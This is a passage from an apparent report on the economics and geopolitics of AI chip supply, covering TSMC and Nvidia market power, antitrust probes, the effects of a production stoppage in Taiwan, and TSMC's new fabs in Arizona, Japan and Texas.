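TSMC has market power in manufacturing, with about 75 percent of the foundry market and a larger share at the leading edge, while Nvidia has it in accelerator design. Akimitsu puts the AI accelerator market share of one firm, evidently Nvidia, at 86 percent. That share alone would add 86² = 7,396 points to the concentration index, about four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

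Ownership of computing power is less concentrated. A few large cloud companies hold much of it, but the cloud market's concentration index is only 1,410. Akimitsu puts the index for AI models lower, at about 1,150, with no provider above 19 percent of usage. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a platform that sends requests to many models, so they probably miss most of what developers sell directly to customers.

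Companies with power at one stage of the supply chain limit the companies at the next. TSMC's allocation of manufacturing capacity caps the number of GPUs Nvidia can sell, Nvidia chooses which cloud companies get them first, and the cloud companies choose which AI developers to supply. A developer can therefore run short of computing power even when several cloud companies compete for its business.

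Large buyers with their own accelerators, such as Google and Amazon, have bargaining power because they can threaten to buy fewer GPUs. Nvidia's largest cloud and internet customers, which it calls "hyperscale", provided $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The reported growth rates imply that their share was about 69 percent a year earlier. Smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled their spending over that year.

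Nvidia has a reason to encourage this shift, because smaller cloud companies have no accelerators of their own and depend more on Nvidia. It has committed $540 billion to suppliers and customers, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Suppliers account for $390 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing for small cloud companies that buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit. Such financing can increase competition among cloud companies while making it harder for AMD or Google to sell them accelerators.

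### How successive mark-ups raise the price

When TSMC and Nvidia each add a margin, Nvidia's margin applies to TSMC's margin as well as to the production cost. Suppose TSMC spends $700 to make and package the silicon for an accelerator, and the memory and other parts cost $3,500. These figures are invented but close to the earlier estimates for Nvidia's B200.

| Amount | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
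| TSMC's price | $700 ÷ (1 − 0.664) | $2,083 |
| Cost of all components | $2,083 + $3,500 | $5,583 |
| Price at Nvidia's margin | $5,583 ÷ (1 − 0.748) | $22,156 |
| Price through a design partner with a 52% margin | $5,583 ÷ (1 − 0.52) | $11,632 |

If TSMC charged only its costs and Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, the accelerator would sell for $16,667. TSMC's gross profit of $1,383 therefore adds almost $5,500 to the buyer's price.

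A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's mark-up but still pays TSMC's. Google also pays a design partner, so it replaces Nvidia's mark-up with a smaller one. If the partner earns the margin estimated earlier for Broadcom, Google saves 47 percent in this example. It spends some of that saving on engineers and software, which Nvidia pays for out of its gross margin. After such expenses, TSMC kept 58.7 percent of its revenue and Nvidia about 67 percent. All these margins are company-wide averages, and the margin on a particular chip may differ.

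Economists call this problem double marginalization. Akimitsu traces the idea to Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies sells less, at a higher price, than a single monopoly would. Suppose buyers want 100 − P chips at a price of P, and each chip costs 20 to make. A single company that both designs and manufactures the chip earns most by selling 40 chips at 60 each, for a profit of 1,600. If the designer and manufacturer are separate companies that each set their own mark-up, the manufacturer charges the designer 60, and the designer sells 20 chips at 80. Their combined profit is 1,200, and buyers get half as many chips and pay a third more for each.

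This result assumes that the manufacturer could make more chips. If it can make only 15, they sell for 85 each whether the manufacturer charges the designer 40 or 60, because the designer will sell all 15 either way. In a shortage like the current one, a lower mark-up at TSMC would mostly increase Nvidia's profit, not the number of GPUs. TSMC has chosen to charge less than the market would bear, which probably helps explain why Nvidia's margin is higher than TSMC's. Mark-ups will have more effect on output once capacity catches up with demand.

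### How advance purchases can shut out rivals

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by its November results, up from $279 billion. They probably cover memory and other parts as well as TSMC's wafers. Nvidia's production costs in the latest quarter were about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of purchases at that rate. Nvidia will use them up faster if its sales keep growing.

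Akimitsu calls it "foreclosure" when a company uses a bottleneck to deny competitors an input they need. A large buyer can achieve something similar by reserving more than it can use. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, of which Nvidia needs 60 and its rivals want 40. If Nvidia reserves 75, the rivals get only 25. Nvidia has to pay for 15 wafers it doesn't need, but the strategy can still be profitable if the shortage of competing chips lets Nvidia raise its prices enough.

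The available evidence doesn't show that Nvidia has bought up capacity to keep rivals out. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's use of CoWoS packaging grew by more than half in 2025 and its TPU supply kept rising quickly in 2026, so Nvidia's purchases have not kept Google out of the market. A start-up is more vulnerable because it has no history of large orders, but public figures don't show how many start-ups' accelerator designs failed to get capacity. TSMC's inspections of data centres also make it harder for a designer to reserve wafers and leave the chips in storage.

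Advance purchases can even help rivals if they lead suppliers to build more. In the earlier newsvendor example, TSMC loses $10,000 on each missing wafer and $10,000 on each idle one, so it builds enough to have a 50 percent chance of meeting all demand. If a customer promises to cover $7,500 of the loss on each idle wafer, TSMC's loss falls to $2,500, and it should build enough to raise that chance to 80 percent (10,000 ÷ 12,500). Rivals may be able to use some of the extra capacity if the customer's sales disappoint.

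The effect of a supply commitment on competition depends on when it applies. TSMC can't add clean rooms within a year, so a reservation for next year mainly determines who gets the wafers it can already make. A reservation for 2029 can still lead TSMC to build a new fab. The public total for Nvidia's commitments doesn't separate near-term reservations from later ones.

US law makes it hard to win a case based on overbuying. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The US Supreme Court required proof that the high bids made the buyer sell its own products below cost, and that the buyer would probably recover its losses later. The first requirement would be hard to prove against Nvidia, which sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. A prosecutor would have a better chance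 of challenging conduct beyond buying, such as a contract that forbids a supplier to serve competitors.

### Google's conflicting roles

Google designs TPUs, uses them for its own Gemini models, rents them out through its cloud and supplies them to developers of competing models. It also owns shares in one of those developers, Anthropic. Supplying TPUs to Anthropic earns Google money but helps Anthropic compete with Gemini.

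Competition economists compare such incentives by weighing the profit a supplier gives up against the business it would win from its weakened rival. Refusing to supply pays if

d × G > S

Withholding a TPU from a rival is profitable for Google if dG > S, where S is the profit Google loses by not supplying the TPU, G is the profit it would make if it won all the business the rival could then no longer serve, and d is the share of that business it would actually win. If S is $4,000 and G is $10,000, Google has to win more than 40 percent of the business. If the rival can replace half of the missing computing power with GPUs or Amazon's Trainium, G falls to $5,000 and Google has to win more than 80 percent.

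A shortage makes refusal more tempting, because Google can use the TPU itself. If its own products could earn $3,000 with the chip, a refusal would cost only $1,000. With G at $10,000, Google would need to win 10 percent of the rival's business to recover that. The numbers are invented, but they show why a supplier that treats competitors fairly when chips are plentiful may behave differently when they are scarce.

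In practice, Google has mostly favoured TPU sales. It committed large numbers of TPUs to Anthropic even though its own cloud was short of capacity. Google will earn money from Anthropic's minimum payments, and its stake in the company will gain value if Claude does well. It has also worked on TorchTPU, which makes it easier for outside developers to leave Nvidia.

In SemiAnalysis's comparison, an Ironwood cost an outside buyer 17 percent more per hour than it cost Google, and outsiders could not yet split inference efficiently between groups of TPUs, as Google's own teams could. Neither gap proves discrimination, because a supplier normally charges outsiders more than its own cost, and outside software often lags behind internal tools. Better evidence would be Google delaying a rival's chips while delivering its own on time, but no such case is public.

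Anthropic evidently takes the risk seriously, since it wants to depend less on the cloud companies that compete with it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Google had not gained material influence over the company. That decision came before the large TPU agreements and the share purchases of 2026.

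### Competition investigations

Nearly all the known cases concern Nvidia:

| Authority | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Nvidia's sales practices, investments and acquisitions | open, no charges |
| US Justice Department | Groq licence and hiring deal | formal request for information sent |
| US Justice Department | $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face | questions to companies in October 2026 |
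| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in AI chips | "nearing the end" in July 2026, no date for a ruling |
| European Commission | purchase of Run:ai | approved without conditions in December 2024 |
| China's market regulator | conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |

The broad US investigation into Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Officials want to know whether Nvidia put pressure on buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. They have also asked whether it offered larger allocations of chips to customers that agreed to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors, as 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The reports describe questions from officials, not findings. In a shortage, though, a cloud company that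 prefers another firm's network switches may buy Nvidia's anyway if it fears getting fewer GPUs.

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to a deal worth about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hire its founder and other executives without buying the company. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this would be hard to prove because the licence is non-exclusive, so control of Groq has not formally changed hands. Officials would have to argue that the deal worked like a merger. They could seek fines but are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Nvidia says the deal promotes innovation and benefits consumers.

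Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open AI models. The site hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million users, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, for example by making models easier to run on its own chips than on TPUs. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other chip and cloud companies. By late October, the department had not publicly issued a second request, the demand for documents that starts an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

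In November, the news site *Semafor* reported three Justice Department matters that could involve Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026). The report does not mean that charges are near.

The French antitrust probe into Nvidia started with a raid on its local offices in September 2023. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that the French competition authority warned in 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA. The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies share GPUs among many tasks, because it expected customers to have enough alternatives.

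China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The Chinese regulator approved the purchase on conditions, including fair supply to Chinese customers. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions and China's anti-monopoly law, and said it would investigate further. US export controls complicate the case because they prevent Nvidia from selling some products in China.

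TSMC has attracted much less attention from competition authorities. Reuters reported in 2017 that GlobalFoundries, a US rival, had asked the European Commission to investigate TSMC's loyalty rebates and exclusive contracts, but no decision against the company followed.

### What competition law can do about a manufacturing lead

In the United States, a monopoly is illegal only if the company gained or kept it through conduct that excludes competitors, rather than through a better product or business skill. EU law similarly prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one. TSMC's yields and its early investment in new processes are therefore lawful sources of market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated simply because efficient firms win customers.

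A competition authority would first have to define TSMC's market. In July 2024 the company began to describe its industry as "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing and most companies that manufacture their own chips. By that definition, TSMC had only 28 percent of the market in 2023. But authorities normally ask what customers could switch to if prices rose, so the definition is of little use for accelerators. Google can't replace an N3 wafer with capacity at an ordinary packaging contractor, and buyers of the newest accelerators have very few alternatives.

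Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the chain because they lie in foreign or state hands. That overstates the difficulty of reaching private companies that sell to American and European customers. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. US authorities could also act if TSMC barred its customers from using Intel, or if the three makers of HBM agreed on prices.

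Competition law is more useful for stopping particular conduct and mergers than for adding manufacturing capacity. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm in 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. An authority could also stop Nvidia from tying GPU allocations to purchases of other equipment. But it cannot raise Samsung's yields, and splitting TSMC into two companies would not create any new clean rooms. A split could even slow production for a time, since TSMC moves work among its fabs to get more wafers out of them. Governments that want more manufacturers have to rely mainly on subsidies and purchasing.

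### Do custom chips weaken Nvidia or strengthen the largest firms?

Large AI developers can now buy TPUs in volume, so even a developer that stays with Nvidia can use the Ironwood TPU's lower cost per token to negotiate a better price. OpenAI's joint chip with Broadcom will give it similar leverage, and Amazon's Trainium already helps Anthropic avoid relying on one supplier.

Nvidia's results show little damage so far. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and its gross margin rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. This is weak evidence of lasting power because almost any good accelerator will sell during a shortage. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter, but rising costs may be the reason. At unchanged prices, a 13 percent increase in production costs would reduce the margin to 71.5 percent.

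Custom chips also favour large companies. In the earlier price example, a company that ordered its own chip through a design partner saved about $10,500 per accelerator. If the design and its software cost $1 billion, the company would need to order about 95,000 accelerators to recover that money. Broadcom shipped that many TPUs in less than two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up or university that needs 2,000 accelerators would save only $21 million, so it has to buy from Nvidia or AMD or rent from a cloud company.

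On this evidence, custom chips are more likely to shift power from Nvidia to Google and Amazon than to spread it widely. Smaller developers will benefit if the cloud companies compete by passing on the savings from their own chips. But the cloud companies have little reason to lower prices while customers are waiting for capacity, since they can charge the same rent for their own chips as for GPUs.

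TSMC gains whether companies buy Nvidia's GPUs or design their own chips. Every company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with its own design starts bidding for the same wafers, and Nvidia loses some of the bargaining power it has as one of TSMC's largest customers.

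## What a stoppage in Taiwan would do to AI chip supply

If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped, AI developers could keep using the accelerators they already have, but within weeks they would get very few new ones. The fabs recovered from recent earthquakes in days, but a blockade or a war could stop them for months or years. Neither Google nor Nvidia has another source of chips on that scale.

### How much of the work happens in Taiwan

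Some widely quoted shares of chip production are for TSMC, and others are for Taiwan. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, credits TSMC with more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, a share that includes its output abroad. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that plants in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips AI needs.

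In a report that Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted in February, Bloomberg Economics gives a much lower figure for Taiwan, 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic capacity in 2024. The world total probably includes Intel's and Samsung's fabs, which make few accelerators, so 62 percent understates AI's dependence on Taiwan.

The location of each process is a better guide to which accelerators would be affected:

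| TSMC process | Where TSMC runs it |
|---|---|
| 5-nanometre family | mainly Taiwan, with one fab in Arizona |
| N3 | Taiwan only, until the second half of 2027 |
| N2 | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan |

TSMC gave the locations of its N3 and N2 production in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April. Until N3 production starts abroad, the main dies for Rubin, Trainium3 and Google's latest TPUs come entirely from Taiwan. TSMC also uses N3 for the logic dies at the base of some HBM stacks.

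Factories in Arizona can make dies for older accelerators such as Blackwell, but Thompson noted in Stratechery in January 2026 that chips made there had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. AI servers also depend on parts from Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, according to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

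### How production could stop

The possible causes differ in whether the fabs can run and whether finished chips can leave the island:

| Cause | Effect on the fabs | Can chips leave? | Likely length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake like those of 2024 and 2025 | short halt, some wafers lost | yes | days |
| Power or fuel shortage | partial or full halt | yes | until supply returns |
| Cyberattack | tools or utilities fail | yes | days in one past case |
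| Loss of foreign parts or chemicals | output falls as stocks run out | yes | until suppliers return |
| Chinese customs inspections | delays to supplies | some | as long as China chooses |
| Full blockade | halt once supplies run out | no | weeks to months |
| Invasion | probable damage, loss of power and staff | no | months to years |

TSMC has published losses and recovery details for two recent earthquakes. Its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) gives the figures for April 2024, and its *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) gives those for January 2025. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* gives both losses, and TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) gives the recovery time for the second earthquake.

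| | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Structural damage to fabs | none | none |
| Recovery | over 70% of tools in 10 hours, all within three days | normal production within a few days |
| Loss after insurance | NT$3bn (about $92m) | NT$5.3bn (about $162m) |
| Loss as a share of quarterly revenue | about 0.5% | about 0.6% |

The weaker earthquake cost more, probably because it struck closer to TSMC's fabs in Tainan. TrendForce relayed press estimates that it damaged 25,000 to 30,000 wafers in one fab and more than 30,000 in another. The total is about 4 percent of the wafers TSMC can process in a month. The second fab makes older kinds of chips, so the loss to AI chip supply was smaller.

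These earthquakes show that TSMC can restart quickly when it still has power and its buildings and most important machines are intact. In 2024, the fabs had no power cuts and their EUV machines were undamaged. A stronger earthquake under a fab could break those machines, and ASML, which makes them, already has more orders than it can fill.

Lost production is also harder to recover now. TSMC expected to make up most of the 2024 loss within a quarter, but in 2026 its N3 lines have little or no spare capacity. At 190,000 N3 wafers a month, a one-week stoppage would lose about 44,000 wafers. The 60 percent used for AI would be enough for roughly 170,000 Rubins or 360,000 TPU v7s.

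TSMC's *20F 2023FY*, a filing for US investors, warns that most of its plants are in areas that may run short of electricity or water. Taiwan imports most of its energy, including the liquefied natural gas that fuels many of its power stations.

Conflict in the Middle East tested these supplies in 2026. In April, Wendell Huang said TSMC bought helium, hydrogen and other special gases and chemicals from several regions and held safety stocks. He expected higher prices but no near-term disruption. Taiwan's government had secured enough gas to last through at least May, about six weeks ahead.

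Production evidently held up. In July, TSMC reported that revenue had risen 12 percent in the second quarter and that it was using more of its capacity. But the disruption was in one region, and TSMC could still get supplies from others. Huang did not say how many days the safety stocks would last.

In August 2018, a computer virus accidentally spread through TSMC's fabs during a software installation, and the company took about three days to recover. An attacker who infected the fabs and also disabled the power grid or cut undersea cables could cause a much longer stoppage.

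Even undamaged fabs need parts and maintenance for their foreign-made machines. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that they also need specialty chemicals from Japan. Fabs could run for a while on stored chemicals and spare parts, but output would fall as each essential item ran out.

**Blockade and invasion.** Bloomberg Economics describes several levels of Chinese pressure. China could require ships and planes bound for Taiwan to pass its customs inspections, then stop only some of them. A full blockade would close sea and air routes. If China blockaded only ships, chips could still leave by plane, but production could halt because natural gas arrives by sea.

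In an invasion, missiles aimed at military targets could hit nearby fabs, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. Building a replacement for a destroyed fab would take TSMC two to three years, and it would then need more time to install tools and raise yields.

### How a stoppage would reach data centres

TSMC's fabs always hold months of unfinished work. The company had 87 days of inventory in June 2026, including raw materials and partly processed wafers, which data centres cannot use until TSMC finishes them.

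Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) explains that companies can't store or replace chips as easily as oil and gas, because a different chip may need new software and certification. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. The finished goods it held in January 2026 equalled about four weeks of production at its October 2026 rate. Its current stock may be larger, but a blockade would cut off any goods still in Taiwan.

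Once stocks ran out, developers of new data centres would have buildings and power connections but no chips to install. Contracts for future capacity would be the first to fail. Anthropic's expected 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, for example, depends largely on TPUs that TSMC has yet to make.

**Replacement.** Existing accelerators would keep running, but owners could not replace those that broke. Accelerators normally lose value quickly, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). During a stoppage, though, owners would keep old chips longer and could probably charge more to rent them out, as they did in the 2026 shortage.

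A simple example shows the difference between losing growth and losing existing computing power. It starts with 100 units of computing power worldwide and assumes that:

- stocks outside Taiwan add 10 units in the first month, and nobody delivers new accelerators after that
- 5 percent of installed computing power fails or retires each year, starting in the second month
- data centres, power and networks elsewhere keep working
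- without a stoppage, total capacity would grow 3.3-fold a year, the average Epoch AI found since 2022, or would only double each year.

| Months after the stoppage | With a stoppage | Growth of 3.3-fold a year | Growth of twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 108 | 182 | 141 |
| 12 | 105 | 330 | 200 |
| 24 | 100 | 1,089 | 400 |

Two years after production stopped, the world would still have as much computing power as on the day it stopped. After one year, that would already be about a third of what it would have had without the stoppage, or about half if growth had been slower. Developers could still improve their models with better algorithms, but they would have to divide a fixed supply of chips between running experiments and serving customers.

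Assuming that deliveries stop completely is too pessimistic, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas fabs would still make some chips. The 5 percent loss is an invented figure, and at 10 percent the world would have about 90 units after two years instead of 100.

Deliveries could also stop for much longer than the event that caused the stoppage:

gap in deliveries = stoppage + restart time + production time − stocks

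Suppose a blockade lasts three months, the fabs need two months to restart and all unfinished wafers are ruined. New wafers then take six months to make, and stocks cover one month. The gap in supply is 3 + 2 + 6 − 1 = 10 months. If the unfinished wafers survive, TSMC can complete them first and shorten the gap considerably.

### Estimates of the economic loss

The most detailed public estimates come from Bloomberg Economics. Its February 2026 model has five main steps:

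1. It removes Taiwan's chips from world supply, which cuts cutting-edge logic by 62 percent and less advanced chips by 31 percent.
2. It assumes that factories using chips cut their output in the same proportion, since a car or server missing one essential chip can't ship.
3. It uses trade data to trace the losses to other industries, such as metal producers that supply carmakers.
4. It adds losses from shipping disruption and sanctions, using tariffs to represent the sanctions. If an industry suffers both a chip shortage and a fall in exports, the model counts only the larger loss.
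5. It adds a shock to financial markets.

Research on past disasters supports the second step. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters that hit suppliers cause large losses for their customers, especially when the missing part is specialised and hard to replace.

Bloomberg Economics has revised its estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprinted its January 2024 estimate, and CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* reported the latest one in June 2026. A 2022 estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group covers only the revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips.

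| Estimate | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | up to $1.6tn a year in lost company revenue | – |
| Bloomberg, January 2024 | about 5% of world GDP | about $10tn |
| Bloomberg, February 2026 | 5.3% of world GDP | 9.6% of world GDP, or $10.6tn |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | – | more than 8% of world GDP |

The June estimate puts the European Union's first-year loss at about $2 trillion, the figure in the title of *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). CNA reports that Germany would suffer most within the EU because its manufacturers depend on Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths.

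Chips account for much of the expected damage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, a war would reduce South Korea's GDP by 23 percent: 15.5 points from the chip shortage, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance. South Korea also makes most of the world's HBM, so if a war disrupted its ports and factories, accelerators could be delayed even where processor dies were available.

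The February war estimate could be too high because it assumes a full year of fighting, while Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible. It could also be too low, since it leaves out Chinese bans on critical minerals and may understate a crash in AI shares. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world GDP.

Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, went further, saying that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). That comparison depends on how one values the war's losses, so the modelled figures are more useful.

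Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now, and a full blockade unlikely too. It thinks the most likely path is rising tension without a major crisis, at a cost of about 0.2 percent of world GDP in the first year.

### The "silicon shield"

Many people in Taiwan and abroad argue that the chip industry protects the island from attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. They reason that China would lose chips its own factories need, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend its supply.

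Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 8.9 percent and a war by 11 percent. About 58 percent of China's seaborne imports passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to a Washington think tank's report described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). A blockade or war would put those imports at risk even if Taiwan made no chips.

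Pham and Scholten think the protection comes from TSMC's foreign suppliers. The fabs depend on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, so an invader could capture them but couldn't run them for long. If TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would gain by seizing its fabs.

This is a good argument against invading to obtain chips. It is weaker against an attack with another purpose, because a government that wanted to deny chips to the United States would succeed even if the captured fabs never ran again.

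Hsiao argues that China's leaders want unification regardless of any economic benefit. She points out that Chinese regulators are considering barring local companies from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. If Beijing mainly wanted TSMC's output, it would be unlikely to cut Chinese companies off from that output.

The proposal also weakens the shield, because China has less to lose if its AI industry stops relying on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. Export controls already work against that expectation by limiting China's access to advanced chips.

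China's caution may have more to do with military risk than with chips. Bloomberg Economics thinks the Chinese government still sees an invasion as too dangerous, since a failed one would be a disaster for the Communist Party. It also thinks China could attack despite the costs if Taiwan moved towards independence, so chips are not the deciding factor in either judgment.

The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips strengthens any threat to interrupt their supply. China could show that it controls the supply by using customs inspections to delay a few shipments, without firing on a fab. Countries short of chips might then press Taiwan to make concessions. The United States faces a related problem, which *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) calls a "silicon trap". The more US companies need Taiwan, the harder it becomes for Washington to stay out of a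 war.

The Stimson Center reports that US pressure to move chipmaking to America has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry helps protect it from attack. If American companies could get enough chips at home, Washington would have less reason to defend the island.

That point still looks distant. According to another Stimson Center article, TSMC's investment in Arizona is likely to do little to reduce Taiwan's advantages. TweakTown's *Taiwan is king* cites an estimate by Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund that TSMC's overseas fabs would provide less than 10 percent of its output even at full production. Her estimate predates much of the Arizona expansion and is probably too low for the 2030s. But TSMC is also building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and it starts each new process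 there to keep production close to its researchers.

### Could an AI lead make an attack more likely?

Thompson argues that US success in AI could endanger TSMC. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, he writes, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's fabs, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He therefore wants China to depend on TSMC's chips too. He would let it buy Nvidia's accelerators and let companies such as Huawei order from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

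Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes such chip sales. In January 2026 he compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He worries about what China could do with the chips, whereas Thompson worries about how it might react to being denied them. The choice between their policies depends partly on whether a Chinese military with better AI is more dangerous than a China that fears falling permanently behind.

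The worked example shows a problem with Thompson's argument. Destroying the fabs would stop the United States from adding chips, but its existing data centres would keep running. If those data centres already ran AI that gave the United States a decisive advantage, the attack would come too late. China's incentive to attack would be strongest earlier, while it still expected the US lead to grow and thought its own chipmakers could catch up during a stoppage. Chinese leaders would have to time the attack correctly and accept a high risk of war with the United States.

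Hsiao challenges the premise that the US lead in AI is widening. She writes that Chinese models appeared to narrow the gap during 2026, and that most observers measure it in months. In her view, the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted the island long before modern AI existed. That makes an attack motivated by AI alone less likely, but AI could still affect the timing of an attack that China was considering for other reasons.

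Thompson's remedy also needs China's cooperation. If Beijing bars Chinese companies from using foreign foundries, they will not become dependent on TSMC even if the US allows them to order from it.

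## Building leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan

A second place to make advanced chips would reduce the damage from a stoppage in Taiwan. By December 2026, TSMC had one fab outside Taiwan making chips at 5 nanometres or below, in Phoenix, Arizona. It is adding more there and in Japan, and is considering Texas. But AI processors made in Phoenix are still shipped across the Pacific for packaging, and the first US plants that can package them are not due until about 2028.

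### From $12 billion to $265 billion

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix for a single fab costing $12 billion. In 2022, it announced a second fab and raised the total to about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022). *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) covers later increases.

| Date | Total planned | What TSMC added |
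|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12bn | first fab |
| December 2022 | $40bn | second fab |
| April 2024 | $65bn | third fab |
| March 2025 | $165bn | three more fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265bn | at least four more fabs and packaging plants |

President Trump put the figure at $365 billion at a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026. TSMC told Reuters afterwards that the figure was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

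The $265 billion is more than four times TSMC's capital budget for 2026. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule for spending it, because the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the latest $100 billion as funding four more fabs for 2-nanometre or newer chips, but Wei confirmed on the TSMC call that his "four or more" included packaging plants.

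### What stands in Arizona, Japan and Texas

| Site | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | N4 (5-nanometre family) | running | since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | built, installing tools | third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 | under construction | by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | N2 and A16 | early construction | no firm date |
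| Arizona, fifth fab | not announced | ground broken in December 2026 | no date |
| Arizona, sixth fab | not announced | planned | no date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | N3 | under construction | 2028 |
| Brazos County, Texas | 2 nanometres or newer | under evaluation | 2031, if built |

A16 is a 1.6-nanometre-class process that follows N2. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (January 2026) reported that TSMC aimed to have the third to sixth fabs in production by 2030. That looks optimistic for the fifth and sixth, since TSMC broke ground on the fifth only in December.

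In 2022, TSMC planned to start 3-nanometre production at its second Arizona fab in 2026. It completed the building in 2025 but was still installing tools in October 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cites a report that a plant can take up to a year after tool installation to qualify its lines and raise output. The production target of the third quarter of 2027 therefore leaves little room for delay.

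*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that tools would start arriving at the third Arizona fab in September 2027. If installation and qualification go as quickly as TSMC hopes they will at the second fab, N2 production could begin in the second half of 2028.

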